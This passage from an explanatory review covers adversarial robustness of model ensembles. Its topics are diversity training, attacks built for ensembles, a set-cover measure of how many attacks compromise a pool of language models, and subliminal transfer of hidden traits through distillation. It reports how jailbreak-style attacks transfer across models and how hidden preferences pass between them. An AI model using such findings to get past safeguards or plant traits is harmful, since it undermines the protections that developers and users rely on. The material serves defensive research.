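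One feature in these data is far simpler than the rest. When features are closer in simplicity, the training recipe matters more, as the comparison of SGD and Muon showed, so a mixed group of networks could be more diverse.

### Training networks to have different weaknesses

A developer can also train the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, did this with gradients. A model's loss gradient at an input points in the direction of change that raises its error fastest. If two models' gradients point the same way, a change that fools one will probably fool the other. The cosine of the angle between them measures this. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Kariyappa and Qureshi added a penalty to the training loss:

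GAL = log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b))

The sum runs over all pairs of models, and g_a and g_b are the gradients of the two models in a pair. The expression smoothly approximates the largest cosine, so training puts the most weight on the most similar pair.

If two models' gradients are at right angles, an attacker who changes the input in the direction midway between them still gets 71% of the effect on each model that a change of the same length aimed at that model alone would have. With n gradients at right angles to one another, the share is 1/√n, or 45% for five models and 35% for eight. The attacker therefore has to make larger changes but can still raise every model's error at once. For small changes, this becomes impossible only if the gradients cancel out, which for five equally sensitive models requires an average cosine of −1/4 between pairs of gradients.

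The researchers tested ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the architecture and training data but not the weights. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255), the most effective attack left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the diverse one with 50.0%. With a limit three times as large, the figures were 3.2% and 11.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 88.9% to 84.0%.

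*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) focuses on the features that give rise to the models' gradients. The method slightly alters a picture of a ship until one model responds to it internally as it would to a frog, then trains the other models to call it a ship. Each model learns to resist attacks on the others, rather than attacks on itself as in adversarial training. A model can therefore keep fragile features, which help its accuracy, as long as the other models don't share them.

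In an ensemble of three models, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one model also fooled another. For ADP, an earlier method that makes models disagree about the wrong answers, the figure was 60% to 70%. With Kariyappa and Qureshi's method, two of the three models still shared more than 80% of their adversarial examples.

The table gives the accuracy of ensembles of eight networks on CIFAR-10, in percent, for changes of up to 0.03. In the two columns with surrogates, an image counts as correct only if the ensemble correctly classifies all 30 adversarial versions of it.

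| Training method | Clean images | Attacker uses ordinary surrogates | Attacker trains surrogates with the same method | Attacker has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0 | not tested | 0 |
| ADP | 93.4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Gradient alignment penalty | 92.4 | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 32.0 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 74.9 | not tested | 48.9 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0 | 76.8 | not tested | 40.8 |

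About half of DVERGE's protection against attacks made using surrogate models depended on the attacker not knowing the training method. It gave little protection against an attacker with the weights, and adversarial training did much better. This is unsurprising, because DVERGE spreads the weaknesses across the models without removing them. Combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave better accuracy on clean images than adversarial training alone, but less robustness against an attacker with the weights.

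DVERGE can also leave some models with shared weaknesses. In one ensemble of five, trained with a different setting, 79% of the adversarial examples made for the second model fooled the fourth.

### Why different gradients are not enough

A gradient describes a model only in the immediate neighbourhood of an input. Two models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still have nearly the same decision boundary, if both boundaries zigzag. *TRS* (2021) makes this precise with an upper bound on the probability that an attack aimed at a chosen label works on both of two models:

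P(transfer) ≤ (ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean inputs, and ℓ is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's label on a clean input. The size of the attack is ε, the largest possible gradient is B, and S is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. As the input moves, a gradient can change at a rate of at most β, so a smooth model has a small β. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

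As an invented example, let ξ₁ + ξ₂ be 0.1, let ℓ be 3, and let ε and B both be 1. For smooth models with β = 0.2, the bound is 12.5% if the gradients can point in the same direction (S = 1) and 9% if the angle between them is always at least 90° (S = 0). If the models are less smooth, with β = 1, the bound is 34% even when S = 0. Smoothness can therefore matter more than the angle between the gradients.

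The training method in *TRS* penalizes both the cosine between the models' gradients and the largest gradient near each training image. It penalizes the cosine's absolute value because opposite gradients would make the models' predictions contradict each other. In a test on handwritten digits against an attacker who had the weights, an ensemble trained with only the cosine penalty got 0% right, DVERGE got 69.2%, and the full method got 93.0%.

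### Attacks designed for ensembles

These gains shrank when researchers designed attacks specifically for ensembles. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) tested the methods above against an attacker who had the models' weights. On CIFAR-10, most ensemble defenses kept little or no accuracy against changes of up to 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255. Standard attacks had made the defenses look much stronger because averaging the models' probabilities can hide the gradients, and because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when an attack adds them. The new attack adjusts how much each model counts as the attack runs.

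The researchers also found that an attacker doesn't always have to fool most of the models. Suppose an ensemble adds up the scores of its eight models. Seven score the right answer 1 point above a wrong one, and the eighth scores that wrong answer 10 points above the right one. The wrong answer wins by 3 points. Counting each model as one vote would prevent this failure, but the new attack also outperformed earlier ones against ensembles that vote.

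A defender can also pick one model at random for each input, so that the attacker can't know which one to fool. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested this with three DVERGE models. Each was right about 87% of the time on adversarial examples made for the others. Under a standard attack, choosing among them at random gave 43.4% accuracy, about the same as a single network with adversarial training. Under an attack designed for random ensembles, accuracy fell to 14.9%, so the altered images fooled more than two of the three models on average.

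The 87% and the 14.9% are consistent because an attack designed for one model seldom works on another, but an attacker who targets all three at once can look for a weakness they share. A single input may therefore fool all three models even when attacks rarely transfer between them.

### Counting the attacks a group of models can withstand

In 2003 Dan Geer and colleagues warned that one flaw in Microsoft's software could affect most of the world's computers at once, because so many of them ran it. Organizations that use AI models from different developers could be similarly exposed if the models share exploitable weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues call this a vulnerability monoculture in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

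To measure it, they ask how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise a given share of the models. Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest such number divided by the number of models, M:

SAR = k / M

Finding k is a set-cover problem, in which one looks for the fewest sets that together contain all the required items. Each attack corresponds to the set of models it compromises. Take an invented pool of four models, A, B, C and D, and three possible attacks:

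| Attack | Models it compromises |
|---|---|
| 1 | A and B |
| 2 | C and D |
| 3 | B and C |

One attack is enough to compromise half the pool, so the measure at that level is 1/4. Attacks 1 and 2 together compromise all four models, which gives 2/4. If each attack worked on only one model, the attacker would need four attacks, and the measure would be 1. If one attack worked on all four models, the measure would be 1/4. An attacker can break every model individually in all three pools, so testing the models one at a time would not distinguish the pools.

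For real models, nobody has a list of all possible attacks, and even with one the exact problem is computationally intractable in general. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore search step by step. They look for an attack that works on as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. This can overestimate k. In the example, a search that happened to find attack 3 first would still have to compromise A and D separately, for a total of three attacks instead of two. They proved that the estimate is at most

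(1 + ln(τ)/α) · k

where τ is the number of models to compromise. At every step, the search must compromise at least a share α of the models that the best possible attack would. For eight models and a perfect search (α = 1), the estimate can be up to about three times too high.

In practice, nobody can observe α. A high estimate may mean that the models have different weaknesses, or that the search missed a shared one, as happened in early tests of ensembles. α also doesn't measure how hard each attack is to find. It equals 1 when every model needs its own attack, and is also defined as 1 when no set of attacks can compromise enough of the models.

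### Three pools of digit classifiers

In their first experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained three pools of 20 networks on handwritten digits. The networks in the low-diversity pool differed only in their random starting weights. Those in the medium-diversity pool had the same architecture but differed in their training samples, image distortions and regularization. The high-diversity pool also mixed fully connected networks with several kinds of convolutional network.

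With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the high-diversity pool had much higher systemic robustness than the other two, and it kept its advantage under larger changes. Diversity may not be the only reason, because this pool was also the most accurate (99.2% on average, compared with 98.0% and 98.3%). If its convolutional networks were individually harder to fool, they would raise systemic robustness even if they shared the same weaknesses.

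A second experiment avoids this problem by following the same networks over time. The researchers continued training the high-diversity pool on 240,000 images labelled by one teacher network. The number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the pool fell substantially, although the attack success rate on individual networks hardly changed. The networks had acquired common weaknesses when they learned from the same teacher, despite their different architectures.

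### Language models that learn from the same teachers

Developers often train language models on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. If many developers use the same few teachers, their models may become more alike. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested this with two pools of models. One had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama model. They compared the original models with versions trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then with versions trained further on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus. A model counted as compromised when it gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. The table shows the estimated number of distinct attacks needed, averaged over many requests.

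| Models to compromise | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus outputs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| 4 of 8 | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| All 6 | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| 3 of 6 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

The number fell at each step in both pools, but neither teacher consistently caused the larger drop. The first round of training accounted for most of the drop in the pool of eight, and the second for most of it in the pool of six. The researchers report the same trend with other attack methods.

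In a third pool, of ten small models, systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% during training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, while the average robustness of individual models fell by 5.3%. Testing the models individually would therefore have understated the decline.

It is less clear that sharing a teacher caused these declines. Fine-tuning alone may have made each model easier to break, and models that are easier to break individually are often easier to break together. The original models in the pool of six had no safety training to lose, but fine-tuning may have made them better at answering questions of any kind, including harmful ones. A better comparison would add a second pool in which each model has a different teacher. If that pool's systemic robustness fell just as much, fine-tuning itself would be the more likely cause. The digit experiment is stronger evidence for the shared-teacher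 explanation, because the networks' individual robustness barely changed.

### Hidden traits in models that differ

Learning from a shared teacher might also give models the same hidden traits. Cloud and colleagues found no subliminal learning between different base models, but Phantom Transfer passed between unrelated ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which differences between teacher and student stop the transfer.

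The researchers used Pythia, a family of small open language models with several closely related versions. Some versions share their starting weights but were trained on the data in a different order. The researchers fine-tuned teacher models to prefer an animal, had them generate number sequences, and fine-tuned student models on 10,000 of these sequences. They then measured the probability that the student would name the animal in sentences such as "My favorite animal species is the". For comparison, they trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

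Tang and colleagues ran each pair of models many times with different training settings. They counted the runs in which the student's preference was stronger than in every control run for that pair. For those runs only, they calculated how much the student's probability of naming the animal exceeded its matched control's.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median effect in those runs (percentage points) |
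|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians include only the runs that beat all their controls. When both properties differed, 19% of runs did, so the median of 0.8 points doesn't describe a typical run. Still, only about 2% would have beaten their controls by chance if the teacher's preference had no effect. A few effects were large, up to 61 points, so an attacker who could try many combinations might find one that works.

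Each same-model run had to beat 30 controls, while each run with both the starting weights and the data order changed had to beat 56, which is a harder test. This difference can't explain much of the drop from 97% to 19%, because runs with different starting weights but the same data order also had to beat only 30 controls, and just 16% did.

The pattern was less clear in OLMo, another family of open models. The share was 86% for the same model, 37% when only the training text differed, 48% when only the starting weights differed, and 37% when both did. When the training text differed, sharing starting weights did not detectably raise the share.

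Differences between models protected the student even less when it learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, a teacher built from a different model had more effect than one built from the student's own base model. The effect also depended on which model was the teacher. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to all the larger ones tested as its students, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them.

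These experiments mostly used small models and harmless preferences. In Pythia models, the strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text. If an attacker can supply only text, transfer is therefore much weaker when the student is a different model from the teacher, but it is still possible.

### When diversity helps the attacker

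Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking any given model. If an organization runs five copies of the same model, the attacker has a 10% chance of breaking all five and a 90% chance of breaking none. If the five models have independent weaknesses, the attacker has only a 0.9% chance of breaking at least three of them, so majority voting works very well. But the attacker's chance of breaking at least one rises to 41%.

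Whether diversity helps therefore depends on how many models the attacker has to compromise. It helps against someone who wants a widely used product to fail everywhere at once, but hurts when a single failure is enough, as when someone wants a dangerous answer and can put the same request to every available model. The diverse group would score as safer on systemic adversarial robustness in both situations, because that measure is based on the number of attacks needed to compromise many models.

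The calculation also assumes that the weaknesses are independent, but the attacks on DVERGE show that they can be far from independent even after training designed to separate them. A wide choice of public models also gives attackers better surrogates. *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that attacks designed on a varied set of surrogate models transfer better to unknown targets.

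An ensemble of eight models needs about eight times as much computation per input as a single model. Training three small networks with DVERGE took 10.5 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary training and 11.5 hours for adversarial training.

Choosing models with different architectures may not make them harder to exploit. Wu and colleagues' one-pixel shortcut worked on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Differences in the features that models rely on are most likely to help. A developer can train for these differences within one ensemble, but nobody coordinates the features that separate companies' models learn.
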